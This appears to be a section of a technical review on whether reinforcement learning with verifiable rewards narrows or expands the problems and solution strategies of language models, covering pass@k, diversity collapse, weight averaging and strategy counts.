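Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that both measures rose when they tracked OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K over 13 training checkpoints. Pass@1 went from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high initial pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge, which may be true but doesn't explain why pass@256 increased.

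Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that the losses in coverage across three GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-7B fell mainly on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Zhou's remedy is to draw eight samples per problem from the base model before training. If none is correct, the problem gets no reward update, only a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the base model. Both pass@1 and coverage were higher than with ordinary GRPO.

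### Fewer distinct solutions

Pass@k doesn't measure how a model solves a problem, so Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, counted distinct solutions. They drew 256 responses to each problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 from public models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They grouped responses whose character sequences overlapped heavily and counted the groups of correct and incorrect responses separately.

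Reinforcement learning reduced both counts, whether it started from a base model or from a model already trained on another model's written reasoning. Correct responses fell into fewer groups even though the trained model produced more correct responses, which would have filled more groups if their variety had stayed the same.

Supervised fine-tuning increased the number of correct groups. By the same reasoning, this is weaker evidence of greater variety, because a more accurate model fills more correct groups even if its solutions are no more varied. The fine-tuned models had also learned from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, so their new solutions may come more from the teacher than from the likelihood objective. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge not controlling for differences in training data.

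Character overlap is a rough guide to strategy, because it could separate two symmetry arguments that use different notation or group two different methods that use similar algebra. A second analysis compares sentences by meaning. It converts each sentence into a vector, sorts all the sentences into 2,000 clusters, and treats each response as a path through those clusters. In every model, a few clusters received most of the visits, and the number of visits fell roughly exponentially from the most visited cluster to the least. Reinforcement learning made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, which means the models relied on a smaller set of steps, while supervised fine-tuning made it about a third as steep.

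Token entropy does not always reveal this narrowing. In tests by Wu and colleagues, ProRL's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Answers become less varied as a model becomes more accurate, so the fall in answer entropy does not show that the model lost correct methods. But the rise in token entropy did not mean that the model was exploring more answers.

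### Supervised fine-tuning can lose coverage too

Likelihood training on written solutions can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, so reward maximization is not the only cause. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 worked solutions to rephrased GSM8K or MATH problems, periodically sampling 100 responses to each test problem. Pass@1 kept improving until the end of training, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined.

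To check whether variety was disappearing, they measured it on GSM8K in three ways: the fraction of distinct final answers, the similarity of the responses in meaning, and the fraction of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations. The last was the most useful, because solutions that perform different calculations usually differ in substance. Variety fell steadily on all three measures during fine-tuning. By the end, the model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

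The pass@k estimates substitute the observed pass rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, which understates coverage. This bias is a minor concern because it probably makes the reported decline a little smaller than the true one. The error vanishes when a problem's pass rate is 0 or 1, and late checkpoints have more problems near those extremes, so the method understates coverage most at early checkpoints.

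Dang and colleagues connect the two metrics with an inequality. If p is the pass rate of a randomly chosen test problem, then for k of at least 2

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \;\le\; 1 - \Big[\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)\Big]^{k/2}.$$

Fine-tuning raises the bound by increasing the average pass rate, but lowers it by spreading the pass rates apart. If a model solves every problem half the time, its pass@4 is 0.94. If it solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its pass@1 is still 0.50, but its pass@4 is 0.67. The measured pass rates moved toward 0 and 1 during fine-tuning.

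This is consistent with the mass-covering property of the forward KL, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to solutions in the training set but not for overconfidence on new problems. The target here is a finite set of texts, and ten passes through it train a model to reproduce those texts with high confidence. Dang and colleagues compare this to a linear classifier on perfectly separable data, where continued likelihood training drives every predicted probability toward 0 or 1.

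Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning did not restore the lost pass@k. Continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B with PPO from various checkpoints raised pass@1, but pass@k at larger k could keep falling. The workshop version of the work, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, states that pass@k "fails to recover with reinforcement learning or self-improvement".

They also proved a result about a simplified policy that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, both REINFORCE and GRPO end up choosing a single good option with probability 1. Lochab and colleagues observed this behavior in their simulations. With a penalty, if REINFORCE converges, the good options keep their original proportions, as in the tilted distribution. Either way, reinforcement learning should not be expected to add variety to a policy that starts with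 little.

The remedy is surprisingly simple. Take the model after its first pass through the data and the model at the end, and average their weights:

$$w = \tfrac12\,w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac12\,w_{\text{late}}.$$

This weight averaging is a variant of WiSE-FT, a 2022 method for making fine-tuned models more robust to unfamiliar data. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one, so it was better than a compromise between them. Raising the late checkpoint's sampling temperature also increased pass@k, but it lowered accuracy and never matched the averaged model's pass@k.

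The gains carried over to uses that don't require a perfect verifier. When Dang and colleagues chose one answer from many samples on MATH500, by majority vote or with a learned reward model, the averaged Gemma model did 5% to 7% better than the final fine-tuned one. GRPO starting from averaged weights also reached a higher pass@1 with less data than GRPO starting from an early or late checkpoint.

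Pass@k does not always decline at larger scale. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 114,000 examples with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, its pass@k on AIME 2024 never fell. It rose more slowly in later epochs, while pass@1 kept rising steadily. Averaging the weights still helped.

Other studies report that supervised fine-tuning increases coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with DAPO, then drew 256 samples per problem. Across AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench combined, fine-tuning gained 97 problems and lost 46, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and 55.2% with 256, compared with 36.0% and 66.9% for fine-tuning.

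These results are consistent with the decline that Dang and colleagues found, because the fine-tuned model's coverage is compared with the base model's here, whereas the decline is from an early checkpoint to a late one. A model can gain a lot of coverage from new solutions in the first pass through the data and then lose some of it in the next nine.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by accident. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would answer 64% of the problems correctly at k = 1,024 and nearly all of them at k = 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that at k = 8,192, ProRL's base model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 and ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Neither score is higher than random guessing would achieve. Real models don't guess uniformly, but we can't conclude from scores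 like these that the base model reasons better.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that the curves cross because pass@k counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8B DeepSeek model as a judge and confirmed its reliability manually on a smaller set. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024.

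They support this with a theorem about GRPO. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. If a fraction s of the samples is sound and the group of samples is large, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore favors sound reasoning, even though the verifier sees only the answer. With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the averages are 1.18 and −0.30.

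The theorem explains why reasoning tends to improve, but it doesn't rule out a loss of coverage. In the same example, a trace that reaches the right answer gets an advantage of 1.39 whether or not its reasoning is sound. More importantly, the large-group assumption fails on the problems where coverage losses concentrate. When the base pass rate is 0.2%, a group of eight samples contains no correct one 98% of the time, and then GRPO learns nothing from that problem.

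Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that each model solved, but less than 5% of the time. The base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model also had 25 and did so for 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution for five of six hard problems and the trained model for four of six, leaving out one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but they show that many of the base model's rare successes come from sound reasoning.

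Programming is a better test, because a wrong program almost never passes a full set of unit tests by luck. The base models had an advantage at large k there too. Wen and colleagues cite a contrary result from the AceReason-Nemotron team, who found gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, with a lasting lead on a recent version of LiveCodeBench. Guessing is a serious problem for AIME scores at very large k, but it can't explain all the losses.

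The judge may also introduce errors. CoT-Pass@K counts incomplete reasoning as wrong, and base models often skip steps, so part of the trained model's lead may come from fuller explanations. The judge's false approvals also accumulate over a thousand samples, just as lucky guesses do.

### Training for longer

Another reply is that most RLVR runs stop too soon. The paper on ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, suggested that earlier experiments had trained in a single domain, usually mathematics, and for too few steps to explore. ProRL starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and trains with GRPO on several kinds of task. It uses a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model so the policy can keep changing. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL paper reported new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

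*The Invisible Leash?* includes a retest of ProRL. Four of ProRL's developers are among the paper's authors, so this is not a hostile review. The retest used Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, and focused on tasks that the ProRL work had identified as hard for the base model. The results fall into three groups.

On some tasks, ProRL mainly made success more reliable. It solved 96% of difficult graph-coloring problems in one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a few others, including larger graph-coloring problems, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a third set, it fell behind the base model as attempts increased. In a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the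 base model 40%.

Prolonged training can therefore extend what a model solves on particular tasks. But overall, both released versions of ProRL lost more than three times as many problems as they gained. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, including 39 of the 48 problems that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right about different stages of training. It argues that early training exploits what the model already does well and can narrow coverage, while prolonged training explores and expands coverage. The checkpoint data above show the opposite order, since coverage stayed stable or rose slightly early on and fell later. Those runs lasted only 300 to 450 steps, so coverage could still recover with much longer training, but they showed no sign of recovery.

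### Problems the base model cannot solve

The strongest evidence for new abilities would be the trained model solving a problem that the base model fails at any realistic k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found that late updates go mostly to easy problems, and it also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these during ordinary RLVR, both among problems like those in training and in a held-out benchmark. As training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.

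Selection alone would produce some of this effect. Even without training, a model with a true pass rate of 1 in 256 on a problem has a 37% chance of failing in all of the first 256 samples and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. A second experiment in the overtraining study avoids this selection effect by measuring pass@256 across whole benchmarks. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

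A pass rate of exactly zero is a harder barrier, because GRPO makes no update when every sample fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) overcomes this on programming tasks by first rewarding the fraction of unit tests that a program passes. This partial credit was not enough to solve the tasks, but it led the model to pass every test occasionally, less than 1% of the time. Training then switched to the usual all-or-nothing reward. Almost nothing changed for about 450 steps, until the model found the key strategy and its pass@k on that family of tasks rose from zero to nearly 100%.

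This disproves the claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond its base model. It also shows that the base model's limit depends on the reward, since training had nothing to reinforce with a binary verifier but did with a more informative reward.

Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the network, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and presents them as direct evidence of new reasoning abilities. Bangera and Gupta trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from OLMo's internal activity, and the classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints. Neither result establishes whether a model can solve more problems, because it could gain features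 without solving new problems, or solve new problems without getting better at registering mistakes.

Part of the dispute is about what "new" should mean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that a model may almost never solve a problem with several steps even when it can do each step some of the time. If it gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes five in a row only 0.24% of the time. Raising its success rate on each step to 70% raises its success rate on all five to 17%.

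They tested this with invented algebraic systems, so that no model could have seen the problems in pretraining. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 training steps on single operations only, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. After training, the models reliably solved some problems that the base models had failed in every attempt. Success on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates for its individual operations, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

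Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability. Yue and colleagues could reply that the base model's success rate of 0.24% is not zero, and that it gives the model a 27% chance of solving such a problem in 128 attempts and a 99% chance in 2,000. But this reply weakens quickly as problems get longer, because the base model's chance of success becomes negligible in practice. For ten steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 35.

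In the same experiments, the average reward rose, but the models got worse at some individual problems, including some of the single operations they had trained on.

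## How can pass@k fall, and does it mean that strategies were lost?

Apart from sampling error, pass@k on a benchmark can fall only if the model's pass rate falls on at least one problem. The benchmark score averages pass@k over problems, and for each problem pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, which depends on the pass rate p but not on how much each strategy contributes to it. Suppose training removes B and C from the running example but raises A from 0.30 to 0.95. The pass rate rises from 0.40 to 0.95, so pass@k rises at every k even though two strategies were lost.

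### Two problems that share a strategy

Suppose two problems look alike to a model, so on both it tries strategy A with probability 0.30 and strategy B with probability 0.08. Either strategy solves the first problem, but only B solves the second, and no other strategy solves either one. The pass rates are 0.38 and 0.08. Training on the first problem then raises the probability of A to 0.948 and cuts the probability of B to 0.002, so the pass rates become 0.95 and 0.002.

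| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first problem, before | 0.38 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| first problem, after | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| second problem, before | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| second problem, after | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| average, before | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
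| average, after | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The average pass@k curves from before and after training cross between three and four attempts. With 64 attempts, the model already solved the first problem before training, so training can't raise the average there, and the loss on the second problem lowers it. Strategy B became 40 times rarer on both problems, but this lowers pass@k only where no other strategy works.

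The example assumes a severe loss of B. In the earlier calculation with exact gradients, B still had a probability of 0.029 when the pass rate reached 0.99, which would give a pass@64 of 0.85 on the second problem. Training on the second problem as well would help preserve B, because at the start eight samples have a 49% chance of including it. That chance is only 1.6% once B's probability has fallen to 0.002.

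This trade increases the total reward, which reward maximization favors, because the gain of 0.57 on one problem is larger than the loss of 0.078 on the other. It would lower a likelihood objective that included both problems, because the log-likelihood rises by 0.92 on the first and falls by 3.69 on the second.

Some evidence suggests that narrowing spreads between problems. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked how many training questions a model solved during reinforcement learning and compared this with repeated sampling from the base model. The trained model eventually solved fewer. This shouldn't happen if questions do not affect each other, because a question with no correct sample gives training nothing to reinforce, so the model should keep answering it as the base model does. The trained model also gave fewer distinct answers to questions it had not solved,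 though counting answers doesn't show which methods disappeared.

### Why some pass rates fall

Wang and colleagues explain the crossing curves by polarization, in which training drives some problems' pass rates toward 1 and lowers others. They inferred this from the shape of Yue and colleagues' published curves. Their own training runs raised pass@k throughout the range they tested, so they don't show polarization causing a fall. The MaxRL experiments provide better evidence of polarization, because GRPO pushed pass rates on GSM8K training problems toward 0 or 1.

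After Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations, the models reached pass rates of at least 12.5%, averaging about 60%, on 22.6% of the multi-step problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. A problem with no success in 128 attempts could still have a true pass rate of about 2.3%, but luck can't produce a rise this large. Performance on some single operations fell, mostly in the Llama and Gemma models, and this did not lower overall pass@k.

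Zhou's *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* offers a reason why a particular pass rate might fall. It models each problem as having one correct family of traces, with probability w, and one incorrect family. The exact optimum of KL-penalized training would raise w on every problem. But a group of eight samples contains no correct trace 43% of the time when w is 0.10 and 92% of the time when w is 0.01. GRPO then makes no update from that problem, while updates from other problems keep changing the shared weights. As a result, the correct family may become too rare to sample before training has reinforced it.

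Zhou then assumes that the model eventually commits fully to one family, and that it chooses the correct one only if w starts above some threshold. If the threshold lay between 0.08 and 0.38, the two problems in the example would end with pass rates of 1 and 0, and average pass@k would be 0.50 at every k. Zhou does not claim that GRPO must lead to this full commitment.

Zhou's remedy replaces reward updates with a KL penalty on problems where the base model fails all eight attempts. The penalty applied to 70% of the training problems. The table gives percentages on the Omni-MATH test set. GRPO and the remedy each had three runs, and the other rows are single runs.

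| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO with anchored problems | 29.0 | 73.0 |
| GRPO without the protected problems | 26.7 | 70.5 |
| GRPO with 70% of problems protected at random | 22.4 | 69.7 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on all problems | 23.8 | 70.3 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 22.9 | 70.8 |
| GRPO stopped at step 300 of 1,000 | 25.0 | 70.2 |

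The gain over GRPO appeared in all three runs, and none of the simpler controls matched it. However, simply leaving out the protected problems produced almost half of the gain. That fits poorly with Zhou's explanation, because leaving them out also discards the rare correct samples that might have saved those problems. The count of lost problems is less reliable than the scores, because Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 problems among those the base model rarely solves but only 201 among all problems, even though the first group is part of the second.

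Yuan and colleagues point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256 on a problem barely rises once the model can solve it occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts and its pass rate really is 1/8, the chance of failing all 256 attempts is about 10⁻¹⁵, so further updates on that problem have almost no room to improve pass@256. In their runs, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

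By epoch 20, across those two benchmarks and AIME 2025, the model had gained 38 problems that the base model failed in 256 attempts and lost 152 that the base model had solved. Yuan and colleagues checked how many of these changes could be luck. If a problem's pass rate had not changed and two batches of 256 samples contained five correct ones, all five would fall in the first batch only 3% of the time. The losses are better established than the gains, because the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times, while only three of the 38 gained problems were solved that often after training.

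The interventions reduce updates on problems the model already solves. The baseline, W-RF, is a version of reinforcement learning that gives correct samples less weight than wrong ones. Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) builds on W-RF by estimating how much each problem can still add to pass@k. BBG gives 67% of the weight to problems with no success in eight attempts, 23% to those with one success, and none to those with four or more.

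| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| W-RF, 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| W-RF, skipping problems solved 6 or more times in 8 | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| BBG | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Each row is a single run, and one point on Minerva is fewer than three problems. Still, stopping after five epochs recovered most of the lost coverage on OlympiadBench without a new algorithm, though it lowered pass@1 by about two points. Saturation explains why late updates cannot help pass@256, but not why they hurt it. The harm must come from the updates' effect on other problems, as in the two-problem example.

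Zhou withholds reward updates on the hardest problems, those where all eight samples from the base model fail, whereas BBG gives most of its weight to problems where all eight samples from the current policy fail. Both raised pass@256 above the base model's.

The two findings may both hold because ordinary GRPO does nothing on these problems to counter changes caused by updates on other problems. BBG gives each of eight failed samples a reward of −1. On the second problem in the example, this would lower the probability of A, the failing strategy, and raise that of B. Zhou's anchor would instead keep B's probability near its original 0.08. Neither study tested the other's method, so this explanation remains a guess. Zhou's result does suggest that updates on easy problems need not reduce coverage if something protects the hard ones.

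### Counting every solution

Finding out whether strategies disappear requires looking at the solutions themselves. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, did this with Countdown, where a solver can list every valid way to reach the target. They counted expressions that differ only in the order of additions or multiplications as the same solution. They tested a model trained from Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and a public series of GRPO checkpoints, and measured the percentage of all valid solutions that each found in 320 attempts per problem.

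| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

The PPO run also shows polarization. At step 50 the model solved 91 of the 150 problems at least once, and its average pass rate on those 91 was about 8%. At step 275 it solved only 58, but its average pass rate on those was about 74%.

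On those 58 problems, all of which the model had also solved at step 50, the share of valid solutions it found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. Problems that became unsolvable cannot explain this drop, and higher accuracy should have raised the share. The drop is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning removes distinct correct solutions. However, it is measured from step 50, and the untrained model found fewer solutions than the final one because fewer than 3% of its outputs were in a valid format. Training therefore first expanded the range of solutions the model found and then narrowed it.

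Zhou and Li also asked whether the model had forgotten how to carry out the missing solutions or had just stopped starting them. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation. Of the groups the model used at step 50, 28 never appeared in 320 attempts at step 275. When they wrote the opening for the model, as in "Let me try: 4 *", it completed a valid solution from the right group 53% of the time, compared with 48% at step 50. The difference is within the margin of error, so the ability had survived even though the model no longer used it. Asking the model at step 275 for a different method barely increased the share of solutions it found.

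The 33 problems that the model lost between steps 50 and 275 are a real counterpart to the second problem in the example. The model still didn't solve them with 2,048 attempts each. When the researchers inserted a workable first step into its failed attempts, it reached a solution 17.6% of the time. When the insertion left out the first step, it reached one 11.7% of the time, so much of the benefit came from the chance to start again. A missing first step appears to explain only part of the loss on these problems.

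Zhou and Li also partly restored the earlier weights by blending layers 20 to 28 of the late model with the same layers from step 50. On 100 problems, this raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering pass@1. The method resembles the weight averaging of Dang and colleagues, and the result suggests that averaging may work partly by bringing back openings that the late model had stopped using.

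### Sorting solutions by method

Most mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so researchers have to sort samples by method. Zhou and Li give a case that closely matches the running example. In a GSM8K problem, Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5 and has 110 left. Qwen2.5-7B worked backward from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After direct reinforcement learning, the model never worked backward in 64 attempts, and it set up the same equation in 53 of them. Both models have a pass@64 of 1 on this problem. Chance can't plausibly account for a drop from 10 to 0, though the researchers picked this problem as an illustration.

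Across six mathematics benchmarks, pass@64 barely changed for the same pair of models, from 75.4% before reinforcement learning to 76.0% after. But the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30%, and the proportion of distinct calculation sequences fell from 0.78 to 0.44. These last two measures include wrong attempts, so part of their decline comes from fewer errors.

*DyJR* (2026), a paper on reusing recent correct traces during training, used a language model to group 16 responses to each of 50 problems by their core mathematical idea. To find the number of digits in a large product, for example, the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, sometimes paired factors of 2 and 5 to make powers of ten and sometimes used logarithms. It used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems, compared with 12% after GRPO. The average number of strategies per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.3 after GRPO, but only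 to 2.2 with the paper's own method.

These counts include coherent wrong attempts, so some of the strategies GRPO removed may never have worked. A second experiment in *DyJR* has clearer categories. The researchers first taught a model five ways to reason about database queries, each with its own opening phrase. Before reinforcement learning, a set of 32 responses to the same question included all five about 80% of the time. After GRPO, it included only one 95% of the time. The phrases make the count reliable, but the reasoning after a phrase may not follow the method it labels.

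Counting only correct solutions removes the doubt about failed strategies. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts the distinct correct solutions in eight samples and splits the average into pass@8 and the average number of extra solutions beyond the first. On the first problem of the two-problem example, pass@8 rises from 0.98 to 1.00, while the average number of extra solutions falls from 0.45 to 0.02. In experiments with three model sizes and five kinds of task, the number of extra solutions fell by 98% to 99% for a 0.5B model and by 42% to 72% for larger ones. It could fall even when pass@8 improved.

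A more accurate model produces more correct solutions, which by itself can raise the number of strategies counted. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided this effect in *The Illusion of Diversity* by comparing exactly eight correct solutions per model on each of 441 MATH500 problems. They removed the final answers, converted the reasoning into vectors and grouped solutions whose vectors were close together. Two people labelled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones, and agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). On pairs reserved for testing, the automatic grouping had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84.

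A 7B model trained with GRPO used an average of 2.31 strategies per problem. With VEPO, a method from the same paper that adds an entropy bonus for correct traces only, the average was 2.68. Pass@32 on MATH500 was nearly identical, at 92.4% with GRPO and 92.6% with VEPO. This is the most carefully checked of the strategy counts, but it doesn't include the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how many strategies GRPO removed. The average of 2.31 does mean that GRPO had not reduced every problem to one method.

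*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also used a language model as a judge, to count the distinct strategies among up to 32 correct solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. Its method, ROVER, scored 6.8% higher than GRPO. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses such a judge during training to group the samples for each problem, and increases the reward for correct samples in small groups. Unlike a bonus based on trace probability, this can protect C specifically, as long as the judge recognizes it.

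Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of methods. Zhou and Li measured the OLMo-3 7B models before and after their reinforcement-learning stage, which followed two other stages of fine-tuning. Pass@1 rose from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the proportion of distinct calculation sequences fell only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.76. On the cookie problem, the final model still worked backward in 6 of 64 attempts. OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 differ in model family, data and training recipe, so comparing them does not show what preserved the variety.

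### Where the measures disagree

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared several stages of training and found that diversity of meaning fell while diversity of n-grams (short runs of consecutive words) stayed stable or rose. A model that always used A but varied its phrasing would produce this pattern. The effect of reinforcement learning depended on the model's starting point. In one line of models, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. In another line, which had already lost most of its variety, it increased diversity of meaning on most tasks.

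*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) applied three measures to the same correct GSM8K solutions from a Qwen2.5 model. The methods it compared include "Unlikeliness", which rewards improbable correct traces, and R1-Zero-Div.

| Model | equations | n-grams | meaning (vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.032 |
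| GRPO | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.016 |
| Unlikeliness | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.100 |
| R1-Zero-Div | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.125 |

GRPO's solutions are less varied than the base model's on all three measures. Results for the unlikeliness reward are mixed, with the lowest n-gram diversity but three times the base model's diversity of meaning. A high score is also hard to interpret. R1-Zero-Div's 0.99 means that almost every equation differs between solutions, but the equations could include irrelevant steps. Differences between the vectors used to compare meaning could reflect a change of topic or style.

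Token entropy also rises with varied phrasing, and it includes wrong answers. Fu and colleagues address the second problem with "effective entropy", which counts only correct traces:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-r(y)\log\pi(y)\big] = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y)\mid y\text{ correct}\big].$$

The second form shows that effective entropy increases with the pass rate and with anything that makes correct traces less probable, such as greater length. A model could double its effective entropy by being correct twice as often with the same mix of strategies. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that effective entropy combines accuracy with variety, which is why they counted strategies separately.

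Counting strategies tests most directly whether any were lost, but the count depends on how finely the judge divides methods. A judge could treat setting up an equation and working backward as two strategies or as two ways of writing the same algebra. The count also depends on which responses are included. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) reports one count for all responses and another for correct ones, because a model can try many ideas when only one works.

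A rare strategy can also seem lost because the sample is small. If a model uses C in 2% of its attempts, there is a 27% chance that C won't appear in 64 samples. The Countdown experiment shows that a model can still carry out a solution that never appeared in 320 attempts.

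## Do mass-covering objectives keep more solutions?

If the mode-seeking direction of the KL divergence causes the loss of strategies, a more mass-covering objective should prevent it. Several groups have trained models with such objectives, and most report better coverage or more varied solutions. But their objectives compare different pairs of distributions, and some methods with a reputation for covering modes minimize a reverse KL or a squared error. The results depend on the target distribution as well as the divergence.

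### Training toward the filtered distribution

The most direct test comes from Kruszewski and colleagues, who train toward the filtered distribution p\*, where the base model's correct traces keep their proportions. Their method, α-DPG, minimizes an α-divergence:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,p_*) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big[1-\sum_y \pi(y)^{\alpha}\,p_*(y)^{1-\alpha}\Big].$$

This divergence approaches the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, it stays finite even when the policy sometimes gives wrong answers. Training can therefore use p\* directly as its target, which is not possible with the reverse KL.

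The update is an ordinary policy gradient in which each sampled trace earns the pseudo-reward

$$R(y) = \left(\frac{p_*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1.$$

A wrong trace gets −1, and a correct trace gets more the further its probability is below its target, p\*(y). Computing p\*(y) requires the base model's probability for the trace and its pass rate on the problem. The researchers estimate the pass rate from the four samples per problem already used for training, and an estimate from 128 base-model samples worked no better. All the samples come from the policy, even at α = 0, so forward-KL training does not require sampling from the target.

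Suppose reward maximization has raised the running example's pass rate to 0.99, with A at 0.955, B at 0.029 and C at 0.006. The table shows how a step of size 1 along the exact α-DPG gradient would then change each logit.

| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | −0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

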